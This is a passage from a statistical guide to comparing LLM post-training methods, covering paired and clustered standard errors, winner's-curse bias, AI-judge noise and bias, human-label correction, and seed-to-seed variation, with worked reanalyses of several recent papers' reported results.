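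Authors can also start with a single test of whether the models differ at all. Repeated-measures analysis of variance splits each score into an overall average, a model effect, a question effect and a remainder. It then compares the variation between models with the remainder in a ratio called $F$. Removing the question effect serves the same purpose as pairing when comparing two models. For scores of 0 and 1, Mandujano Reyes recommends checking the result with the Friedman test, which uses only how the models rank on each question.

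Six real models answered 1,497 multiple-choice questions, with accuracies ranging from 23.8% to 29.1%. The repeated-measures test gave $F = 4.45$ and $p = 0.0005$, strong evidence that the models were not all equally accurate. An analysis that ignored which question each score came from gave $F = 2.90$ and $p = 0.013$. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction.

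A reader can approximate $F$ from a table of means. If the standard errors are similar, it is roughly

$$F \approx \frac{\text{variance of the methods' means}}{\mathrm{SE}^2\,(1 - r)}$$

where $r$ is the average correlation between methods. For the six models, this gives 2.9 when $r = 0$, nearly the same as the analysis that ignored the questions. A correlation of about 0.35 reproduces the 4.45.

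Many tables print asterisks without p-values, which makes it harder to correct for multiple comparisons. *MixDPO* compares two versions of its method with DPO on three datasets and two base models, for twelve comparisons. Paired tests found five significant differences, two of them losses to DPO. The unpaired formula suggests that four of the five would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. The fifth, an 8.5-point gain for the LogNormal version, has an unpaired p-value of about 0.014, above the corrected threshold of 0.0042. Its paired p-value might be low enough, but the table doesn't give it.

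### Selecting the best method

A correction for multiple comparisons limits false claims that methods differ. It does nothing about the score of the winner, which tends to be too high because a method that comes first has usually had some luck. Suppose several methods are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.0 points. The best score then exceeds the true value by these amounts on average:

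| Number of methods | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

If five equally good methods had independent errors, the gap between the best and worst scores would average 4.7 points, which many readers would take for a real ranking. Testing the methods on the same prompts makes this gap smaller on average, because part of the error then moves all the scores together.

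The same thing happens when a paper tries several settings of one method and reports the best. In a dialogue experiment with 100 test prompts, the BPO paper tries eight values of a parameter $\lambda$ for its preferred loss and gets win rates of 48.0%, 53.5%, 52.5%, 56.5%, 57.0%, 53.5%, 47.0% and 46.0%. Its main table lists the 57.0%, next to 48.5% for DPO. A win rate on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points, and the eight results have an SD of only 4.3, so noise could account for most of the variation. However, the win rates rise and then fall as $\lambda$ increases, as they would if there were a real optimum. Even so, the average over the eight settings is 51.8%, and a new test of the best one would probably give less than 57%.

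A method with more settings to try has more chances to get a high score by luck. The SimPO paper tuned every method in its comparison, which is fairer than tuning only its own. A full search of the ranges it lists would cover 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. If the paper had chosen the best combinations by AlpacaEval score and all the settings were equally good, the extra combinations would give SimPO an advantage of about 1 point. That is small beside SimPO's 8.3-point lead over DPO, but it would matter in a comparison as close as the one between SimPO and BPO.

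The MixDPO results show how much a lead can change between tests. The paper's headline gain, on the PRISM dataset with the model Pythia-2.8B, is 11.2 points, from 51.09% for DPO to 62.29% for the version called Gamma. In an appendix table that compares eight variants with one DPO baseline, the same two methods score 58.67% and 64.00%, a gain of 5.3 points. The two tables appear to use different sets of test prompts, since the percentages correspond to 210 and 256 wins out of 411 in the main table and 176 and 192 wins out of 300 in the appendix. With 300 prompts, the unpaired p-value for the smaller gain is 0.18.

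Authors can avoid this bias by choosing the winner on one set of prompts and scoring it on another. With 600 prompts in three random, disjoint subsets, they could pick the best method or setting on one subset and report its win rate on the other two. The standard error would rise from about 2.0 to 2.4 points, but the luck that helped the method win would no longer inflate its reported score.

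## Related prompts, sampled answers and AI judges

Method A's standard error of 2.0 points is correct only if its 600 prompts are independent. If many are versions of the same question, the true standard error can be more than twice as large, and a random split into subsets won't show the difference.

### Sixty questions with ten paraphrases each

Suppose the author wrote only 60 questions and paraphrased each into ten prompts. Each set of ten is a prompt family. A model that handles one version well will usually handle the others well too, so suppose two scores in the same family have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$.

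For a family of $b$ prompts, the variance of the total score is the sum of $b$ variances and $b(b-1)$ covariances:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{b} s_i\Big) = b\sigma^2 + b(b-1)\rho\sigma^2 = b\sigma^2\,[1 + (b-1)\rho]$$

The expression in square brackets, called the design effect, is the factor by which dependence multiplies the variance. Here it is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, so the 600 prompts hold about as much information as $600/5.5 \approx 109$ independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{5.5}$ to 4.6 points, and A's 95% interval widens from 58–66% to 53–71%.

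| How the author splits the prompts | Expected subset SD | Divided by $\sqrt{3}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases scattered at random | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Each family kept in one subset | 8.0 | 4.6 |

Scattering each question's paraphrases across the three subsets gives 2.0, the same as for independent prompts. A hard question then lowers all three means by similar amounts and barely affects the spread between them. Keeping each question's paraphrases in one subset gives the right value on average, but an estimate from only three means is still very imprecise.

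It is better to use all 60 family means. Their SD is about 36 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{60}$ gives 4.6. If the families differ in size, a clustered standard error does the same job:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{f}\Big(\sum_{i \in f}(s_i - \bar s)\Big)^2}$$

It adds up the deviations within each family $f$ before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction accumulate.

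Another option is to bootstrap whole families. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well language models recognise AI-written scams, resamples its 20 scenario families and keeps every variant of each family drawn. It uses the same draws for every model, which preserves the pairing between models. With only 20 families, a bootstrap interval of this kind is about 9% narrower than one based on the $t$ distribution.

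Writing more paraphrases reduces the standard error much less than writing more questions. With one prompt per question, the 60 questions give a standard error of 6.3 points. Using ten paraphrases of each question reduces it to 4.6, and no number of paraphrases could bring it below 4.4.

The standard error of a comparison between two methods depends on how strongly the paired differences correlate within a family. Kaplan tested two traits with 30 questions each, in six paraphrases per question, and found that the correlation among paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three, which implies a correlation of about 0.4. Tripling the variance would raise the standard error of A's 4-point lead over B from 1.8 to 3.1, and the p-value from 0.03 to 0.20. With ten paraphrases per question, a correlation of 0.03 would be enough to make the lead non-significant.

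### Two studies with few sources and many prompts

*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tests whether chat models predict that users will ask for harmless things. In each prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless and a harmful request, and the message stops just before the result. The model's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" show which request it predicts. Each of ten harmless tasks is paired with each of ten harmful tasks in four arrangements, which gives 400 prompts from only 20 tasks.

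Every prompt here pairs a harmless task with a harmful one, so it belongs to two families, one for each task. Nguyen therefore uses two-way clustered standard errors. Their variance is the variance clustered by harmless task plus the variance clustered by harmful task, minus the variance clustered by pair, which would otherwise be counted twice. The intervals use a $t$ multiplier of 2.26, for 9 degrees of freedom. Disjoint subsets could not account for both families, because every harmless task appears with every harmful one, so any split leaves some task in more than one subset.

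One of the paper's pooled results seems to lack this correction. The more dislike a model expresses for a harmful task when asked directly, the more that task shifts its coin-flip prediction, with a correlation of 0.62 over 60 points and a p-value below one in a million. That p-value is consistent with treating the 60 points as independent, but they come from the same ten harmful tasks in six models. With ten independent points, the same correlation would give $p = 0.06$.

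Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, started from 200 harmful English requests and produced up to 15 versions of each in 60 languages, up to 180,000 prompts in all. To get confidence intervals, they resampled the 200 original requests, keeping all versions of each request together. The open model Apertus-8B gave harmful answers to 8.5% of the English originals (interval 5.0% to 12.5%) and 10.1% of the translated versions (8.4% to 11.9%). The translated set had up to 900 times as many prompts, but its interval was only about half as wide. If the prompts had been independent, it would have been about a thirtieth as wide.

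They did not use this method to test differences between kinds of prompt. Adding local people, groups and events to the requests raised Apertus-8B's rate to 12.2%, and a test across 58 languages gave $p < 0.001$. But all the languages share the same 200 requests. Resampling the requests gives an interval from 8.4% to 16.5% for the localised prompts. This contains the interval for the translated prompts, so by Nicholls's rule for nested intervals, the increase is not significant for a new set of requests.

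### Answers drawn at random

When a model answers each prompt once, its item scores include decoding noise, the luck of which answer it happens to sample. An author can reduce this noise by collecting $k$ answers to each prompt and averaging their scores:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{prompt}} + \frac{V_{\text{decoding}}}{k}\right)}$$

$V_{\text{prompt}}$ is the variance of the model's average score across prompts, and $V_{\text{decoding}}$ is the typical variance in score between answers to the same prompt. The table assumes that there are 600 unrelated prompts and that decoding accounts for a third of each model's item-score variance.

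| Answers per prompt | Standard error of A's win rate | Standard error of A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Sampling more answers per prompt improves the comparison between models much more than it improves the single model's score. Pairing has removed most of the variation between prompts, so randomness in decoding accounts for about 80% of the variation that remains. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, the models' randomness made up 81% of the noise.

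Answers to the same prompt are also related, so the author has to average them for each prompt before calculating a standard error. Treating five answers to each of 600 prompts as 3,000 independent scores would give a standard error of 0.9 instead of 1.7.

Some authors avoid sampling by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable word. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. In a long chain of reasoning, a temperature of zero can also commit the model to early choices that are not typical of its answers.

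Repeating the whole test on the same prompts measures only decoding noise. In the example above, A's win rate would have an SD of about 1.1 points across repeats. Averaging many repeats would give a very precise win rate for those 600 prompts, but it would not show how A would do on 600 others. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measuring decoding noise alone is sufficient only when the researcher cares about that specific set of questions.

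Several well-known benchmarks report only this kind of error. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives AI agents 89 tasks to do on a computer, calculates its intervals from repeated attempts at the same tasks. Messing found that these intervals separated 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software running the agents, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals were clearly too narrow to rank the models, although overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own method in the system card for GPT-5.

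*The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) reports the two kinds of error in separate tables and states which source of variation each table describes. The main table shows variation across three rounds of generation. The second gives bootstrap intervals over prompts, computed by resampling prompts with all their answers kept together. On one test, the unmodified model's unsafe rate is 38.6%, with an interval over prompts from 35.6% to 41.6%.

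### Random errors and shared biases

An AI judge can also change its verdict when it judges the same answer twice. This random error is part of the item scores, so the standard error includes it. It also pulls win rates toward 50%. If a judge gets 10% of its verdicts wrong at random, true win rates of 62% and 58% become 59.6% and 56.4%, and the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2.

Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, had small judges score each answer five times and averaged the scores. On harmlessness, this raised a Llama judge's correlation with GPT-4 from 0.42 to 0.52, but a Mistral judge's only from 0.64 to 0.65. GPT-4 is also a judge, so these figures measure agreement, not accuracy. Repeated scoring helps less when a judge is already consistent. Kaplan's classifier gave 98.5% of 600 replies the same label the second time and accounted for only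 2 to 16% of the noise in comparisons.

A bias shared by all subsets doesn't show up in the subset SD. Suppose A writes longer answers, and the judge's bias toward length adds 5 points to A's win rate on every subset. The results change from 59%, 62% and 65% to 64%, 67% and 70%, but the SD is still 3.0. Adding more prompts would narrow the interval around the estimate without removing the 5-point bias.

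Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, tested for biases of this kind on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions. They asked four AI judges for an overall verdict on each answer and separate verdicts on five criteria. Averaged over the judges, these were the correlations between each criterion and the overall score:

| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
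|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.88 |
| Safety | 0.73 |
| Conciseness | 0.11 |

These correlations can't show that style caused the verdicts, because better models may be better at several things at once. Feuer and colleagues got stronger evidence from a second experiment, in which they altered the answers of one DPO-trained model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%. Making the answers as short as possible lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The changes weren't equally large, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a false fact may affect one sentence. Still, a judge that lowers the score by only 13% when every answer contains a serious error is a poor measure of honesty.

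Newer judges have the same problem. In *Style over Substance*, Samanta, Shohan and colleagues tested several, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on conversations with several participants. The judges' agreement with humans, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.11 to 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That task is harder than judging single answers, so the result may not apply to ordinary win rates.

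Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel when the same judge scores a model before and after a change, if those biases affect both versions equally. Preference training often breaks that condition, because it can change the length and tone of answers. Kaplan's check, which compares two samples from the same model, can't detect this, since both samples have the same style.

A better check is to score the answers again with a different judge, as Neuwinger and colleagues did for 5,000 responses. Two other judges agreed with the original on whether an attack had succeeded with kappas of only 0.40 and 0.46, mainly because the original was stricter. Under the original judge, translated attacks were more successful than English ones by 4.1 to 5.7 points in three comparisons on models without the paper's safety training. All three gaps also appeared under one of the new judges, at 3.5 to 10.5 points.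 Two appeared under the other, and its third estimate was too noisy to tell. The choice of judge therefore affected the size of the finding, but its direction was fairly robust.

### How much the choice of judge adds

If an author wants a win rate to hold for other reasonable judges, the choice of judge is a further source of error. In simplified form,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}$$

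where $J$ is the number of judges and $\sigma_J$ is the SD of their average scores. If $\sigma_J$ is 3 points, one judge and 600 prompts give A a standard error of 3.6. Ten times as many prompts would reduce it only to 3.1, while three judges on the original prompts would reduce it to 2.6.

Messing estimated such components, along with those for prompt wording and repeated calls. One test had three judges rate 141 answers for safety. Differences between the judges' averages made up 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular answers another 16.7%. In applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% too small. (Kaplan cites the range as 40 to 60%.)

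In another experiment, Messing used matches between models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average over a panel of three AI judges and five wordings of their instructions. Nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording contained this average reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. This coverage measures consistency with the panel, not with the truth. But averaging over the panel also raised agreement with human votes, from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges scored answers from 1 to 5, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they picked a winner.

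*CyclicJudge* (2026) also found that the choice of judge matters. For all five models it tested on the benchmark MT-Bench, scores varied more between judges than between repeated answers. For the GPT model, the variance was 0.339 between judges and 0.076 between repeated answers. This is compatible with Kaplan's finding that the scorer adds little noise, because Kaplan measured how often one classifier changes its verdict on the same answer, not how much different judges disagree.

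There are two reasons not to apply Messing's percentages directly to a comparison of training methods. First, three judges give a very imprecise estimate of the variation among all suitable judges, just as three subsets give an imprecise SD. Second, if one judge is stricter than another, this affects both methods' scores and largely cancels in the difference between them. Any tendency of particular judges to favour particular methods does not cancel, and Messing's framework does not yet separate it out.

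### Correcting a judge with human labels

Averaging over judges can't remove a bias that they all share. For that, an author needs some human labels. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to use them to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The human labels provide estimates of the judge's true positive rate (TPR), the share of real failures it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of good answers it flags. If the true failure rate is $R$, the judge will on average flag

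$$R_J = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,R$$

In Kaplan's data, for example, a classifier flagged 77% of answers known to contain harmful medical advice and none of the correct answers. It flagged 54% of the answers from one fine-tuned model, so the true share of harmful answers would be about 70% if the classifier's error rates were the same for that model.

To certify a model, Feng and colleagues convert the limit $\alpha$ into a limit on the judge's scale, $\alpha' = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,\alpha$. They then subtract a margin for uncertainty. At the 5% level, the model passes if the judge flags a smaller share than

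$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

where $n_J$ is the number of answers that only the judge scores, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of failures and good answers in the human-labelled set. The last two terms account for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

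Suppose at most 5% of answers may be harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones. The developer has 200 human labels, ten of them for harmful answers.

| Evidence | True harmful rate at which the model has an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 10,000 judge verdicts, error rates known exactly | 4.4% |
| 200 human labels alone | 2.5% |
| 10,000 judge verdicts, error rates estimated from the 200 labels | 1.9% |

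Feng and colleagues call the difference between 4.4% and 1.9% the oracle gap. It is so large here that the developer would do better to ignore the judge. For this judge to help at a true harmful rate of 2%, their condition requires it to flag fewer than about 0.5% of harmless answers. The same judge would help if the limit were 25% and the true rate 15%, so a judge that is useful for common failures can be useless for rare ones.

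For answers from the model Alpaca-7B, the corrected test did better than using human labels alone when the judge was reliable. An alternative, prediction-powered inference, usually did even better. In its basic form, it averages the judge's scores over all answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on the labelled ones. The method also works for win rates.

To compare A and B, an author needs human labels for both methods' answers. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can depend on the answers being judged, so rates measured on one system may be wrong for another. It recommends correcting scores only where the human labels cover the system under test, and otherwise reporting a range of possible values. The correction also adds noise. If the judge's error in the difference between A and B has an SD of 40 points per prompt,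 estimating the average error from 200 labelled prompts gives a standard error of 2.8 points, which is larger than the 1.8-point standard error of A's lead.

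## Differences between training runs

Method A's 4-point lead over method B comes from one trained model of each. The paired test gave that lead a standard error of 1.8 points, which covers variation from prompts and sampled answers but not from training runs. The SD over disjoint subsets doesn't measure variation between training runs either, because all three subset scores come from the same weights. If A's run turned out 2 points better than A usually does, all three subset means would be about 2 points higher and the subset SD would still be 3.0. The test therefore supports the claim that this A model beats this B model on prompts of this kind, but not yet the broader claim that method A beats method B.

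### The prompt part and the training part

Suppose the researcher trains each method $R$ times with different seeds, tests every model on the same $n$ prompts, and compares the two averages. The variance of the difference is then roughly

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 \approx \frac{\sigma_d^2}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_T^2}{R}$$

Here $\sigma_d$ is the SD of the paired differences across prompts, about 44.5 points in the example. The run-to-run SD, $\sigma_T$, is how much a method's win rate would vary between training runs if the test had unlimited prompts. The 2 is there because each method's win rate varies separately between training runs, and the formula assumes that both methods have the same $\sigma_T$.

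If $\sigma_T$ is 1.5 points, one run per method gives a standard error of $\sqrt{1.8^2 + 2 \times 1.5^2}$, or 2.8. The 95% interval for A's lead widens from (0.4, 7.6) to (−1.5, 9.5), and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.15. Five runs per method reduce the standard error to about 2.1. An average lead of 4 points would then be right at the significance threshold.

The figure of 2.1 is conservative, because each new model also samples new answers, so averaging over runs reduces decoding noise too. If decoding accounts for a third of each model's item-score variance, as in the earlier example, five runs with one answer per prompt would give a standard error of about 1.4.

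The SD of the win rates from several training runs on the same prompts gives an estimate of $\sigma_T$. Decoding noise inflates this estimate slightly, and for method A it would turn a true 1.5 into about 1.9. The SD across runs leaves out variation from the choice of prompts, so on its own it is as incomplete as the subset SD.

### More runs or more prompts?

With a run-to-run SD of 1.5 points, and the prompt part held fixed as runs increase, A's lead has these standard errors:

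| Runs per method | 600 prompts | 2,400 prompts | Unlimited prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Unlimited | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 |

With one run per method, the standard error cannot fall below 2.1 however many prompts are used, so a lead of less than about 4.2 points cannot be significant. Going from five runs to ten gains almost nothing with 600 prompts. Runs and prompts contribute equally to the variance when $R = 2n\sigma_T^2/\sigma_d^2$, which is 1.4 runs for 600 prompts and 5.4 runs for 2,400. Above that number of runs, the prompts are the larger source of error, and they are usually cheaper to add. For a study with 600 prompts, it therefore makes sense to train a second and perhaps a third model per method before collecting more prompts.

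Repeating training for only the new method helps little. Five runs of A and one of B give a standard error of 2.5, because B's score still has all the random variation of a single training run. Reporting the best of A's five runs would be worse than reporting a single run, since the best of five is on average 1.7 points too high.

### Twenty versions of DPO

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, carried out a controlled comparison with repeated runs. Li trained plain DPO and 19 variants of it on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with five seeds each. The code, data and optimiser were the same throughout, and each variant used its published default settings. The test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems with exact answers. These are six of the twenty results:

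| Method | Mean accuracy | SD over five runs | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

After a Bonferroni correction for 19 comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0026, no variant performed significantly better than plain DPO. Only SimPO differed significantly from it, and it performed worse.

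DPO's SD of 2.3 points across training runs is larger than the 1.4-point standard error from the choice of problems. If two equally good methods both had DPO's SD and were each trained once, their scores would differ by more than 4 points about one time in five. A paper that trained each method once could therefore easily report a gain as large as ORPO's 4.1 points for a method with no real advantage.

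Li's results don't quite support the conclusion that changes to the loss function are worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO. Before correction, the 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from about 1.3 to 6.9 points, so ORPO may well be better in this setting. Li also states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a 1-point effect, which doesn't fit SDs of around 2. If both methods had DPO's SD, the true gap would have to be about 4.6 points for 80% power without a correction and nearly 8 with one, so the study would probably miss a variant that was 3 points better than DPO.

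These results all concern mathematics. A program checked each answer against the correct one, and the preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at GSM8K's training problems. The differences between variants could be larger or smaller for harmlessness or helpfulness.

### Seeds that changed nothing

Li also found a bug that had made repeated runs identical. In PyTorch, the library used for training, a component called DistributedSampler sets the order of the training examples. It has its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code didn't change it, so runs with different seeds made exactly the same updates. Three DPO runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored 51.18%, which gave an SD of zero.

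After the repair, three new DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. SimPO had previously scored 43.4% every time, which gave a false standard deviation of zero. Its new runs scored 36.9%, 38.1% and 41.1%, so the old score was nearly 5 points above their average. The order of the five methods that Li retrained didn't change.

The bug may also have affected the comparison of 20 variants. According to the appendix, 12 of them ended training with identical losses under all five seeds, yet the results table gives every variant an SD above zero. Identical training followed by deterministic decoding should give identical scores, so the source of that spread is unclear.

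For DPO, the SD was 2.3 points in the five-seed comparison and 0.75 in the three repaired runs. (Li reports 0.61 instead of 0.75, from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of two.) The SDs of 2.3 and 0.75 are consistent, because an SD of 0.75 from three runs is compatible with a true value as high as 4.7.

Anyone who gets an SD of exactly zero across training runs should check that the final losses differ before calling the method stable.

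### Rankings that reverse with model size

More seeds at one model size don't show what happens at another. Li trained five methods on both the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one:

| Method | 1.5B | 7B | 7B, looser scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

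SFT fell from first to last, swapping places with SimPO. Because of the bug, each 7B figure effectively comes from a single run. If runs at this size had an SD of 2.1 points, SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT would still be 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its 2-point lead over DPO could easily be.

SimPO's first place also depends on the scoring rule. The main scores count an answer only if it appears in a prescribed format. When the scorer accepts correct numbers in other formats, DPO comes first, SimPO falls to fourth, and SFT stays last. The 7B models were trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, whereas the smaller models had all their weights updated. Li tried both methods at 3 billion parameters and found little difference, so LoRA is an unlikely cause of the reversal.

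### How much do training runs differ?

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured run-to-run variation in a safety score. They took 25 pretraining datasets, three pretraining runs on each, and two rounds of the same safety training on each resulting base model, for 150 models with 1 billion parameters. The safety training consisted of SFT followed by DPO. The score was a model's average non-refusal rate on about 3,200 prompts, with 20 answers to each. They divided the variance between models into three parts:

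| Source | Share of variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% |
| Pretraining run | 32% | 16% to 59% |
| Safety-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% |

A study that repeats only the preference training, from a single base model, captures only the 19%. Its result may still be specific to that base model.

Estimating the average for a pretraining dataset from a single model gave a standard error of 3.4 points, and using three models from separate pretraining runs reduced this to 2.0. When Chang and colleagues compared two datasets using one model from each, the ranking was the reverse of the one given by the six-model averages in 23% of cases. If the variance shares also hold on this scale, the safety-training seed, which changed only the order of the training examples, produces an SD of about 2 points by itself, somewhat more than the 1.5 assumed for A and B.

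Fixing the seed doesn't make a training run repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice from its original seed, then gave all the base models the same safety training. Across prompts, the non-refusal rates of models from these same-seed runs had an average correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for models from different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base model. Tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the arithmetic are enough to make training runs diverge. The paper states clearly that the error bars for these reruns show how much a result would change with other prompts, "not with other base models".

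Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found larger differences in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek and changed only the seed between three runs. On the same 1,000 questions, the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with an SD of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written.

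They describe the variation between runs as "roughly twice as large" as the ±3.4-point sampling error, without saying which figures they compare. The SD between runs is 1.3 times the 3.4-point figure, and the range is 2.3 times that figure. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is 1.7 points and the SD is 2.5 times as large. Their 95% interval for the SD runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points, so any ratio based on it is very uncertain.

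The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation. The model with that score left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two. An SD describes such a pattern poorly, and the failure could easily be absent from a sample of two runs. Other measures hardly changed, as all three models reasoned in Greek and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. An author therefore can't assume that a run-to-run SD for accuracy also applies to harmlessness.

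Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, with an SD of 4.4, detecting a 6.3-point effect with 90% power would take about 11 runs per recipe, and detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They didn't have the resources to do either number of runs.

In a smaller example, Mendi and Bent (*Why2Speak*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to decide when to speak in a group conversation. The model's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, was 0.536 before this training, 0.520 after training with one reward and 0.549 after training with another. The researchers repeated one objective with several seeds and found that those runs differed by about as much as these three scores, which they therefore treated as indistinguishable. They warn that anyone who compares rewards using one run each can mistake seed variation for an effect of the reward.

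### DPO runs that barely differ

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) reports much smaller variation. It compares ordinary DPO with the paper's own variant on seven base models and three sets of mathematics problems. The SDs across three seeds were 0.3 to 0.5 points, while the variant led ordinary DPO by about 4 points or more.

One possible reason is that the seed set only the order of the data and the starting values of one small layer, with the base model's weights fixed. Part of the training also used a very low learning rate, which should keep runs from a common starting point close together. But the repaired seeds in Li's study changed only the order of the data, and SDs across three runs still ranged from 0.3 points for IPO to 2.2 for KTO and SimPO.

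Such small SDs are harder to reconcile with the size of the test sets. Each has 150 problems, so one answer is worth 0.67 points. For an SD of 0.4, two runs could typically disagree on only about 0.5% of problems, which is less than one problem per test set. Kübler and colleagues found that rounding errors alone changed 1.3% of scores when they reran an unchanged model. That rate would give an SD of about 0.7 on a test of this size.

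The SDs are also too similar. An SD from only three runs varies so much that it has at best about an even chance of falling between 0.3 and 0.5 after rounding, yet all 42 do. The first baseline score, 64.2%, isn't possible with one answer to each of 150 problems, since 96 correct answers give 64.0% and 97 give 64.7%. The scores may come from more problems or from several answers per problem, but neither is in the description of the test.

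Mohsin and colleagues also report $p < 0.0001$ for all 21 comparisons, from paired tests on three seeds. With 2 degrees of freedom, that requires a $t$ of about 100. In the first comparison, where the lead is 4.5 points, the three paired differences would need an SD below 0.08 points. If the runs varied independently with the printed SDs, $t$ would be about 16 and $p$ about 0.004. That would still be good evidence of a difference between the methods, but it would not meet the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0024. Until someone explains these figures, they are weak evidence that DPO runs generally agree to within half a point.

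Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) give a more convincing example of a stable result in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations, first with SFT and then with DPO, and repeated this with five seeds. On 1,560 test texts, DPO raised the score for overall meaning by 8.9 points on a 100-point scale and the score for details by 7.0. The SDs of these gains across seeds were 1.0 and 0.9. Each gain was about eight or nine times its SD, so any one of the runs would almost certainly have led to the same conclusion. But these gains came from adding DPO to SFT, and the gap between two versions of DPO is usually much smaller.

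### Why cross-validation is different

In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher trains a new model for each part of the data. With five folds, the first model trains on folds 2 to 5 and is tested on fold 1, and so on for the other folds. Every item gets a score from a model that never trained on it, and the five fold scores come from five sets of weights. The table of results can look just like one from disjoint subsets, because both can report a mean and an SD over five parts of the data.

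*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) distinguishes evaluating a trained predictor from evaluating a learning algorithm. The predictor's score varies only with the test data, while the algorithm's score also varies with the training data and the random seed. Disjoint test subsets evaluate the predictor, and cross-validation evaluates the algorithm.

Their formula for the variance of an average over $K$ random splits into training and test data is

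$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{HO}}^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\tau$$

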